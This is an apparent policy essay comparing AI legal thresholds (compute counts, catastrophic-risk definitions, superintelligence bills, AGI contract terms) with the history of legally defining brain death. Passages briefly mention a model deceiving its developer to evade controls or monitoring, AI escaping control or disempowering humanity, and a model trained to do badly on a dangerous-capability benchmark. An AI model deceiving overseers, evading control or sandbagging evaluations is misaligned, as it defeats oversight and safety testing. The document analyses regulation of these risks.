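Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Openly released models aren't exempt. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before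 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 51 doesn't name the "appropriate technical tools" for recognizing high-impact capabilities. Official technical standards might eventually help, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead. Until regulators settle on a test of capability, they will probably classify most models by the number of operations used to train them.

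The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed its rules for other kinds of high-risk AI, but left the 10^25 threshold in place. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to that figure.

### California and New York

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California then used the same number.

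Under *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that has started training a model and intends to use that much computation is already a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

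The statute separately defines the danger. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
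- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information don't count if the public can already find that information in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse its chatbot by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions.

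Since the definition covers only frontier models, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" under California law, whatever it can do. This is a little like Melanie Bacchiochi's situation in Connecticut, where the statute could recognize her death only if she was an organ donor. The California legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and left those models to later legislation.

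California's rules for reviewing its definitions suggest some reasons to use computation. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third. A capability test does badly on the first because there is nothing to test until training is under way.

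Every frontier developer in California must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

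Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute doesn't specify those thresholds. So California has defined the catastrophe and the amount of computation, but left each large developer to decide which capabilities could cause that catastrophe.

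New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original act identified large developers by computation and the amended act identifies them by revenue. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

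Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, renew it at least every two years, and fund the office that oversees them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also specifies that a fall in a company's share value is not property damage, so a model that caused a billion-dollar stock market loss would not have caused a catastrophe on that basis alone.

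### Superintelligence in Congress

The relevant federal definitions are still in bills. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills on AI. Some could displace the state definitions. A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models.

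Two other bills try to define superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers of any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, to join a Department of Energy testing program. Developers who deployed such a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

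The bill defines artificial superintelligence separately, by three characteristics that a system must have or could easily be modified to have:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

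A system with all three would not be illegal. The testing program would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely, and develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization.

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is much looser. It covers any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. This breadth might do little harm in the bill itself, because the program would collect data on the likelihood of such events rather than punish them. It would be a serious problem if another law used the definition as grounds for shutting a system down.

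Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the second bill on September 3, 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. MeriTalk reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. A separate provision would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

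The two definitions cover very different systems, despite their similar wording. Hawley and Blumenthal require human-level performance in *most* domains, together with autonomy and a potential for dangerous self-modification, while Sanders and Casar require only that a system match people in a *broad range* of domains. Many people would call such a system AGI or something less. Someone could argue that today's best models already qualify, since they write software, prove theorems and interpret contracts about as well as many people who do so for a living. The broader definition carries a much heavier penalty. A court would have to decide what "broad range" means before it could tell whether the law banned a future technology or an existing product.

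### The companies' thresholds

The leading developers had written capability thresholds into their own policies before California required them to publish any. These policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies revise them often, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. In the 2025 versions, the thresholds were roughly as follows.

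| | OpenAI ("High" level) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons of mass destruction | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
| Hacking | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws | No formal threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
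| AI research | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Speeding up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| Safeguards | Protection against misuse before release; for AI research, security against theft | Stronger protection against misuse and theft; for AI research, also a written case about risks from the model's own goals | Stronger security against theft, and a review of the case for safety before release |

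OpenAI also had a higher level, "Critical", which required safeguards while a model was still in development. One way for a model to reach this level was to produce a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024.

These thresholds are much closer to what people fear than a count of operations, but they are harder to apply. Someone has to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", and who counts as a novice. The novice in OpenAI's policy has a basic technical background in a relevant field, so a trial with complete beginners could miss the ability the policy describes.

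OpenAI at least used fixed points of comparison. It measured a model's help with biology against the tools available in 2021, and its help with research against what OpenAI's staff could do in 2024. A model therefore couldn't drop below the threshold just because other models had caught up with it, as it could under the EU's definition.

Company policies have also acquired some legal force. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and California also requires large developers to comply with theirs. As a result, a company that commits to precise and demanding thresholds creates more ways to break the law than one that writes vaguely. The UDDA also left the tests to specialists, but it required them to follow "accepted medical standards", which no single hospital could write for itself.

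### AGI in a contract

In its 2018 charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would start helping that project instead. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The term AGI became commercially important through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's license covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, so Microsoft had good reason to want a more definite test. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on one in 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

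An accountant can easily understand that figure, but profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on intelligence. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertising might meet the standard, while a much more general system might not because competition had driven prices down. The standard also concerned the profits that systems were capable of earning, so someone would have had to forecast those profits unless everyone waited until they had been earned.

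In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, but it would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to confidential research methods once the panel verified the claim. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply. If the panel has no definition, nobody can predict its decision or easily show that it is wrong.

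The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a finding of AGI would no longer stop them. The companies made this change without publicly agreeing on what AGI meant.

### Attempts to measure AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels that are more precise than the charter. They discussed what a good benchmark would look like but did not build one, so two people could accept the levels and still place the same model on different ones because they chose different tasks to test it with.

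*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to supply the missing tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. The paper selects ten, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing, speed and the storage of long-term memories, weights each at 10 percent, and adapts tests of human abilities to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60 percent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

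Equal weights are easy to understand, but there is no obvious reason why hearing should matter as much as reasoning. A total can also mislead, because a system that scores 90 percent might be slightly weak everywhere, or excellent at nine things and unable to remember anything from one day to the next. If AGI requires a full score, though, the weights don't affect which systems qualify, because a serious failure in any one ability rules a system out. The whole-brain standard is similar in that any remaining brain function is supposed to rule out death.

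Neither proposal triggers a legal duty. Both are useful for comparing systems and tracking progress, but less useful for deciding which models need safeguards, because a model can be dangerous without being general.

### Sorting the definitions by level

These texts use similar vocabulary but have little in common when compared at the three levels that Bernat, Culver and Gert used to analyze death. The table sorts their main content by level, and this sorting is an interpretation.

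| Text | Concept | Criterion | Test or proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Capabilities or impact on a par with the most advanced models | 10^25 operations, open to rebuttal; user numbers |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | Left to each large developer | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Superintelligence | Three characteristics together | 10^26 operations for entry to government testing |
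| Sanders–Casar summary | Superintelligence | Human-level breadth, or the ability to disempower humanity | None given |
| Company policies | Severe harm | Stated abilities | The company's own evaluations |
| OpenAI charter | AGI | Outperforming people at most valuable work | None given |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | AGI | None published | Reported profit measure, then an expert panel |
| Morris and colleagues | AGI as a series of levels | Performance against skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | None built |
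| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | A set of adapted tests |

The EU and California both set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, but the thresholds have different legal effects. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 operations is evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the developer can rebut with better evidence. In California, exceeding 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot avoid that classification by proving that the model is useless.

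Bernat and colleagues complained that the UDDA treated a test as a criterion. That complaint applies more to California's use of computation than to the EU's. But California's approach has the advantage that nobody has to argue with a regulator about what a model can do. The duties are mostly to publish and report, so an occasional unnecessary transparency report seems tolerable. The same rule would be harder to defend if exceeding the computation threshold meant a ban.

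### One model under several rules

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose chatbot using 6 × 10^25 operations. The chatbot is average at most tasks but exceptionally good at virology. In a controlled trial, it substantially helps novices with the skills needed to make a dangerous virus.

In the EU, the chatbot is above the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. The company might argue that its model is well behind the leading ones. The Commission would then have to decide whether one outstanding ability is enough to match "the most advanced" models, and Article 51 doesn't settle that.

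The company has none of the duties of a frontier developer in California or New York, because its chatbot was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. For the same reason, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not require the chatbot to undergo government testing. The Sanders–Casar ban would probably not cover it either, unless someone could show that its skill in virology amounted to an ability to disempower humanity. The chatbot would very likely cross the biological thresholds in the large developers' policies, but those policies apply only to the developers' own models. It would score low on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

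Now suppose that the company spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to make the chatbot better at tax questions. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the chatbot a frontier model in California. The company must now publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, although the chatbot is no better at virology than before. If the company had instead spent the same computation generating synthetic training data, the EU would have counted it, but California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so lawyers could argue about whether the chatbot had crossed the threshold.

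Even above 10^26 operations, the company does not have to publish a safety framework or summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk, because its revenue is too low. Those duties would apply if it became part of a group that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

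## The case for a general legal standard with tests left to experts

A law that relies on a measurement can miss what it was meant to cover. California's law, for example, would miss a chatbot that was highly capable in virology but trained with slightly less computation than the law's threshold. American legislators could have made a similar mistake about death after 1968, because the Harvard committee had just given them a list of tests to copy. Alexander Capron and Leon Kass advised against copying it. They thought legislators should define death in general terms and let doctors work out how to detect it.

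### Four levels

In *A Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death* (Capron and Kass, 1972), they distinguished four levels at which a law might define death. The President's Commission adopted the scheme, and *Defining Death* gives examples of each:

1. **The basic concept**, such as the loss of the organism's integrated functioning, or the departure of a vital principle.
2. **The general physiological standard**, such as the irreversible loss of spontaneous brain functions.
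3. **Operational criteria**, such as deep coma with no reflexes and no spontaneous breathing.
4. **Specific tests and procedures**, such as shining a light into the pupils or watching for movement over a set period.

The criterion that Bernat and colleagues later described corresponds roughly to the second level, and their tests cover the third and fourth.

Capron and Kass wanted statutes written at the second level. A statute at the first level would give little help to a doctor with a patient on a ventilator, and legislators would have to agree on a philosophy before they could pass it. Doctors might well agree on the details at the third and fourth levels, but their agreement would not last. They had already revised the Harvard criteria repeatedly by 1981, and the Commission feared that putting such criteria in a statute would discourage work on faster, cheaper and more accurate tests.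 At least ten countries nevertheless required particular tests by statute or regulation, usually an EEG, an imaging study of the brain's blood vessels, or both.

### Why the legislature should choose

Choosing a standard, the second level, requires a judgment about which losses matter as well as medical knowledge. Doctors can find out what a patient's brain has stopped doing and whether it will start again, but they have no special authority to decide that a person in that condition should be legally dead. That status affects murder charges, inheritance, taxes and mourning. The Commission noticed that hardly anyone disputed doctors' right to apply the standard, though people did dispute their right to set it.

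Courts could also set the standard, but they might do so during a trial. *Death, Definition and Determination of*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, describes two California homicide cases from 1974 in which surgeons had transplanted the victims' hearts. Both defendants argued that the surgeons had caused the deaths by removing hearts that were still beating. One trial judge accepted this argument because the existing definition of death seemed to require it, but an appeals court reversed him.

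A legislature can hold public hearings and settle the rule beforehand. Capron and Kass expected some argument to continue, since doctors and judges would still have to interpret the statute, but within limits the public had found acceptable. The Commission also admitted that legislators draft badly when a subject looks technical and dull, a warning that applies to laws about training computation too.

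### One standard for every purpose

In 1973 the law professor Roger Dworkin suggested asking what difference it makes whether somebody is dead. The answer differs for an insurer deciding whether to pay, a prosecutor deciding whether to charge murder or assault, and a spouse who needs to know whether the marriage has ended. Perhaps each area of law could have its own definition.

Capron opposed this, and the Commission agreed with him. Calling the same person dead for one purpose and alive for another would cause confusion, and nobody had seriously proposed a special-purpose definition useful enough to justify it. If some purpose needs a different line, the law can create a separate status with a different name. For example, many jurisdictions let a court distribute the property of someone who has been missing for years. That person is "presumed dead", but the law doesn't treat them as dead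 if they turn up alive.

Another argument is that it would be unfair for a person's wealth or the usefulness of their organs to affect when a doctor declares them dead.

This part of the position transfers poorly to AI. It would be bizarre for a patient to be dead under the tax code and alive under the criminal code, but a model can reasonably be risky enough to require an incident report without being risky enough to ban. Capron's solution still helps. A legislature that wants several thresholds can give each its own name, so that nobody mistakes a reporting threshold for a finding that a model is dangerous.

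### "Accepted medical standards"

The UDDA states a second-level standard and leaves the other two levels to doctors with the phrase "accepted medical standards". The Commission thought a procedure was accepted if a substantial and reputable body of doctors considered it safe and effective for its purpose. Acceptance didn't have to be universal, but one doctor's private method would not qualify.

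Leaving the tests to experts works only if the experts have standards for them. *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981), which the Commission's medical consultants wrote, acknowledges that the statute relies on such standards. The Commission had assembled leading neurologists, neurosurgeons, pediatricians and anesthesiologists to bring them up to date.

An early case went much as Capron and Kass might have hoped. In 1980 the Washington Supreme Court considered the case of Matthew Bowman, a five-year-old with massive injuries and no detectable brain function. The court adopted the UDDA's standard as state law and explicitly left the choice of tests to the medical profession.

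The Commission had rejected the older phrase "reasonable medical standards" partly because it was unclear whose idea of reasonableness counted. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019) points out that "accepted" has the same defect, because it is unclear who must accept the standards. Idaho, one of the first two states to pass the UDDA, defined accepted standards as the usual and customary procedures "of the community", so a different community might have had different ones.

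### Aden Hailu

This ambiguity mattered a great deal in *Guardianship of the Person and Estate of Aden Hailu*, which the Nevada Supreme Court decided in 2015. On April 1 of that year, Hailu, a 20-year-old university student, went to St. Mary's hospital in Reno with abdominal pain. Surgeons operated to find the cause. During the operation her blood pressure was low and lack of oxygen badly damaged her brain. She never woke up.

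Three EEGs in the first half of April showed brain activity. On April 13 the hospital's director of neurology found that she was not brain dead, because she chewed on the ventilator tube and moved her arms when stimulated. The next day those signs had disappeared. On May 28 doctors took her off the ventilator for ten minutes and she didn't breathe. The hospital told her father, Fanuel Gebreyes, that it intended to withdraw life support, and he went to court.

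The trial judge ruled for the hospital because its doctors had correctly followed the guideline of the American Academy of Neurology, a professional association. Even a doctor who testified for the family conceded that Hailu met the guideline's criteria, though he doubted that its tests could detect activity in every part of the brain.

The Nevada Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It wanted answers to two questions that the trial judge had skipped.

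The first question was whether the guideline was an accepted medical standard among the states that had adopted the UDDA. Saint Mary's argued in its *Answering Brief* (2015) that it was, in Nevada and elsewhere. But its evidence at trial had been little more than a doctor answering "yes", and according to the one report it cited on appeal, the guideline was not uniformly accepted. The justices found far more support in older cases for the Harvard criteria, which included a flat EEG as confirmation. When the court asked why the hospital had done three EEGs if they were unnecessary, its lawyer said, "I don't know." The hospital had done none since April.

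The second question was whether the guideline measured what the statute required, the loss of *all* functions of the entire brain. The trial record had almost nothing on this. The court cited research reporting that the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hormones, still works in many patients whom doctors have declared brain dead.

The court kept Hailu on the ventilator and sent the case back for more evidence. It did not find that she was alive or that the guideline was inadequate.

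The first question probably got more attention than it deserved. Most of the cases favoring the Harvard criteria came from the 1970s and 1980s, although the court was reluctant to tie doctors to a fixed point in the past. The Harvard committee's chairman later said that its members hadn't felt strongly about the EEG.

The second question is much harder to dismiss, because neurologists' acceptance of a test doesn't change what "all" means. Bernat did as much as anyone to defend the whole-brain standard, but he and the neurologist Nathaniel Robbins write in *What Should We Do About the Mismatch* (Robbins and Bernat, 2020) that the accepted tests can only approximate brain death as the law defines it.

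### Nevada names the guideline

The Nevada Legislature responded with *AB424* (2017). As introduced, the bill required doctors to use the Academy's guideline of June 8, 2010, and its official digest mentioned no later versions. The law would have kept requiring the 2010 tests after neurologists had replaced them, which is the mistake Capron and Kass had warned about. The version that passed also covered revisions approved by the Academy and named a separate guideline for children. The Senate vote was 21 to 0, according to Plural Policy's record of *AB 424* (2017).

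The amendment also made clear that doctors don't need the family's consent to declare someone brain dead, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in *Bill defining brain death clears Nevada Senate* (2017). Valley Health System (2017), a hospital company, said it led the effort. Pope reports that the Academy recommends that other states adopt similar language.

Nevada thus answered the court's first question through legislation but left the second unanswered. The amended statute, *NRS 451.007*, still makes brain death depend on the loss of all functions of the entire brain, but it requires doctors to establish that loss with a guideline that may not show it.

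Every way of writing the law has a cost:

- **Leave "accepted" undefined**, and doctors can adopt better tests without asking anyone. But a hospital may have to prove in court that its tests qualify while a family waits. Relias Media, in *Controversy Persists as States, Courts 'Question, Push Back, and Challenge' Brain Death Criteria*, notes that lawsuits in other states have referred to the Hailu decision, though it is binding only in Nevada.
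- **Name one edition of a guideline**, and everyone knows what to do until the edition is out of date.
- **Name the guideline and its future revisions**, and the law stays current, but a private association can change it without a vote. If a revision told doctors to ignore some part of the brain that was still working, the Academy would in effect be rewriting the second level, which Capron and Kass had reserved for the public.

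None of the three options for addressing the mismatch makes the tests for brain death match the legal standard. Robbins and Bernat consider stricter tests, but extra scans cost money, aren't always available and produce errors too, and longer waiting periods would mean fewer organ donors. They also consider a looser statute, perhaps one that refers to the functioning of "the brain as a whole", but nobody has a test for that. The law could also stay as it is while doctors openly admit that the tests are approximate. That is honest, but it means accepting that some patients declared dead will probably not meet the legal definition.

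### AI without a profession

The case for leaving tests to experts is, if anything, stronger for AI than for medicine. Neurologists took 15 years to replace their 1995 guideline, whereas a benchmark for AI models can become useless in months. The European Union has taken an approach fairly close to the UDDA's, putting general duties in the AI Act and much of the detail in a code of practice.

California and New York have done almost the reverse of what Capron and Kass recommended. Their laws define a catastrophe at close to the first level and set a compute threshold as specific as anything at the fourth, but they let each large developer decide the second level, the capabilities that make a model dangerous. A similar statute on death would define it as "the end of life", tell doctors when to start an examination, and let each hospital decide which organs' failure counted as death.

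Critics of deference can reasonably say that there is no AI profession to defer to. Neurologists share a specialty and training, and they could check their tests by seeing whether any of thousands of patients recovered. People who evaluate AI models come from many fields, disagree about methods, and have no past AI-assisted pandemics to check their predictions against. Many of them also work for the companies whose products they are judging, so the standard they accept may be whatever the largest companies already do.

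Medicine didn't have settled standards at first either. When Kansas wrote "ordinary standards of medical practice" into law in 1970, the Harvard criteria were two years old. The President's Commission brought experts together and published their work, which helped create the standards that its own statute relied on. A government could do the same for AI. It could also specify whose approval a standard needs, for instance by requiring that most members of the body writing it have no financial ties to a developer. Organ donation law similarly bars the doctor who determines death from taking part in removing or transplanting the organs.

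This reply is stronger on the missing profession than on the conflict of interest. A neurologist from another hospital can examine a patient with ordinary equipment, and St. Mary's even offered to pay for one. An outside evaluator can't properly examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides access or the law compels it to. How well deference to experts works therefore depends on outsiders' right to examine the model. The European Commission has such a right, but an American law that only referred to "accepted evaluation standards" would not create one.

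### Drafting a clause

Suppose a legislature wants to stop companies from releasing models that would help people make biological weapons. These invented clauses address the problem at each of the four levels.

| Level | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Basic concept | No one may release a model that poses an unacceptable risk of mass harm through disease. |
| General standard | No one may release a model that would substantially increase the ability of a person without specialist training to make and spread a biological weapon. Developers must determine this by accepted evaluation standards. |
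| Operational criteria | A model fails if novices who use it complete laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices who use only the internet. |
| Specific test | A model fails if it answers 80 percent of the questions in version 2 of a named virology benchmark correctly. |

The fourth clause would become outdated first. Once the questions leak into training data, a harmless model might be classed as dangerous because it has memorized the answers. A company could also train its model to do badly on those questions while leaving its other knowledge of virology intact.

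The third would last longer, but it has a less obvious flaw. "Only the internet" will soon include other chatbots, if it doesn't already. As those chatbots improve, the novices in the comparison group will do better, and it will be harder for a new model to double their success rate. A model could then pass even though it is more helpful to a would-be attacker than one that failed two years earlier.

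The first clause might never go out of date, but a company reading it on the day the law passed wouldn't know whether it was allowed to release its model.

That leaves the second, which Capron and Kass would presumably choose. If it were worded to ban any model that could give "any assistance whatsoever", it would repeat the problem with "all functions of the entire brain", because no evaluation could show that a model had passed. "Substantially" is vaguer, but a controlled trial can at least provide evidence about it.

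Even this clause could become obsolete. The Commission hoped that a second-level statute might "remain valid indefinitely". But the old common-law rule, that death is the end of circulation and breathing, was also a second-level standard, and the ventilator made it inadequate. The draft clause assumes that a person makes the weapon and the model helps. If a model could order the materials and run an automated laboratory by itself, it might not increase any person's ability to do the work, and a court would have to decide whether the clause applied.

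## The case for treating the line as a policy choice

Capron and Kass thought that death was a single phenomenon and that a good statute would describe it. Other writers see dying as a series of losses and doubt that any biological fact makes one of them the moment of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares dying to dusk. Nobody can find the instant when day becomes night, but a city still has to decide when to turn on the streetlights, and it can give reasons for the time it picks.

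Some of these writers want a separate legal line for each decision that now depends on death, while others would keep one line and admit that it is a legal fiction.

### Dworkin's question

*Death in Context* (Dworkin, 1973) called the effort to define death "wasted at best". Dworkin thought lawyers needed to know only the legal consequences of a death. In rules on murder, marriage and inheritance, "death" was shorthand for the time when a consequence should take effect, and he thought it would be odd if the same time suited every rule.

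Dworkin thought that someone who shoots to kill deserves the same punishment whether or not the victim survives. He accepted that the law of murder still had to require a death, because juries might otherwise refuse to convict, but that practical reason had nothing to do with transplants. A rule about removing hearts has to balance the safety of dying patients against the needs of people waiting for organs. He wrote that it would be "a mere coincidence" if the two rules ended up with the same line.

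American law already used different lines for missing people. Most states presumed them dead after a fixed period, usually seven years, before distributing their property. But 21 of those states used a shorter period, usually five years, to decide whether a missing person's spouse had committed bigamy by remarrying. Dworkin approved of the difference because he thought owners who returned to find their homes gone had a serious complaint, but he found it hard to worry about the marital rights of someone who had left five years earlier. The period was 25 years in New York for unknown heirs who never claimed their share of a sale, and six months in Virginia for people who had been in the path of Hurricane Camille's floods.

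Capron thought missing people who are declared dead are only presumed dead, which is a separate status. Dworkin had already called such a distinction "fanciful", because a person's status in law is evident only from how the law treats them and their property. In Colorado, a finding of death remained valid even if the missing person turned up alive.

These examples prove less than Dworkin wanted. When a man has been missing for six years, nobody knows whether he is alive, and the state must decide how long to wait before acting on a guess. With a patient on a ventilator, everyone may know what has happened to her brain and still disagree about whether she is dead. But the missing-person rules do show that the law can require more or less evidence depending on how bad a mistake would be. That principle applies well to AI, where a regulator could require a report when there is only slight evidence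 that a model is dangerous, but require strong evidence before banning it.

Dworkin's final proposal was that the law should stop using the word "death." Instead, one statute could forbid surgeons to remove a heart until it had stopped beating, and another could punish anyone who deliberately destroyed a person's ability to function as a conscious being.

Dworkin also considered an objection about removing hearts. Once a surgeon removes someone's heart, that person will soon be dead by every standard, so the line that permits the removal becomes the definition of death in practice. He replied that this assumes brain death should permit the removal, and a legislature might decide that it shouldn't. That is true, but an irreversible decision still settles many of the others. Something similar happens when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone with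 enough hardware can use to run the model. After that, a separate rule about protecting the weights from theft is useless.

### Three questions about one patient

Halevy and Brody (1993), in *Brain Death*, came to a similar position from the medical side. They began with the mismatch that later troubled the Nevada Supreme Court, that patients can meet the standard tests while parts of their brains still work. They considered six ways of dealing with it and rejected them all:

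- **Ignore the exceptions.** There were too many, since hormone regulation often continued.
- **Rely on the existing consensus.** Doctors who disregard hormone regulation have trouble answering people who would disregard everything except consciousness.
- **Add more tests.** Besides the cost and delay, each new technology would add another.
- **Rely on the brainstem, as in Britain.** A patient whose heart will stop within days isn't necessarily dead now, and nobody had supplied a definition of death that would justify this standard.
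- **Rely on breathing alone, as Israel's Chief Rabbinate did.** This also lacked a justifying definition, except for people who accepted the rabbis' legal tradition.
- **Adopt the higher-brain standard.** This had a definition behind it, but it would classify some people as dead who were still breathing unaided.

Halevy and Brody concluded that it was a mistake to look for a single line. Doctors had three practical questions, and each could have its own answer. The table follows the summary by Kodama (2007).

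| Question | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When may doctors stop treatment without anyone's agreement? | Irreversible loss of consciousness | Medical resources have better uses |
| When may surgeons take organs? | When the patient meets the current brain death tests | Balances the lives saved against the need for public support |
| When may burial preparations begin? | When the heart stops | Respects the family's feelings at little cost |

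Under this scheme, nobody would have to pretend that the tests detect the loss of every brain function. Surgeons could take organs from a patient who met the tests simply because the rule allowed it.

The scheme is still very controversial. The first answer would let a hospital stop treating a patient in a vegetative state against the family's wishes. The second conflicts with the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead and must not cause death by taking them. It also lets the demand for organs influence where the line falls, as critics of the Harvard committee suspected it already had. Halevy and Brody at least gave that reason openly, so people could argue with it.

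They are already partly separate. As *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* points out, doctors no longer need to declare a patient dead to withdraw life support. Organ donation is the main decision that still depends on declaring the patient dead.

### Can death be defined at all?

Halevy and Brody argued that death is a process. Winston Chiong argued in 2005 that, whether or not it is, the word "death" has no strict definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains his view through Wittgenstein's remark about games. Chess, football and solitaire resemble one another, but no list of features covers all games and nothing else. "Dead" may work similarly. Unconsciousness, a stopped heart, the absence of breathing and physical decay all count toward calling a body dead, and a body with all of them is certainly dead, but no shorter list identifies death correctly in every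 case.

The strict definitions give strange results in some cases. If death is the end of the organism as a whole, for instance, a severed head that machines kept conscious might count as dead.

Chiong set limits on where society could draw the line. He ruled out the higher-brain standard because it counts patients in a vegetative state as dead, and the heart-lung standard because it might in principle classify a conscious person as dead. That left the whole-brain standard, which was practical and had few unacceptable results. A line chosen as a matter of policy can therefore still be a bad one. For example, a law that classed every spreadsheet as dangerous AI would be wrong, even if nobody could say exactly where danger starts.

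A legislature can't wait for philosophers to find a definition, even though their failure so far doesn't prove that none exists.

### Grandmother is partly dead

Capron and Kass worried that several definitions would make some people "more dead" than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical family being told that Grandmother is partly dead, but less dead than Grandfather, who isn't fully dead either. People expect everyone to be either alive or dead. They also need to know which, because it would cause a lot of trouble if a woman were a widow for her pension but still a wife for her mortgage.

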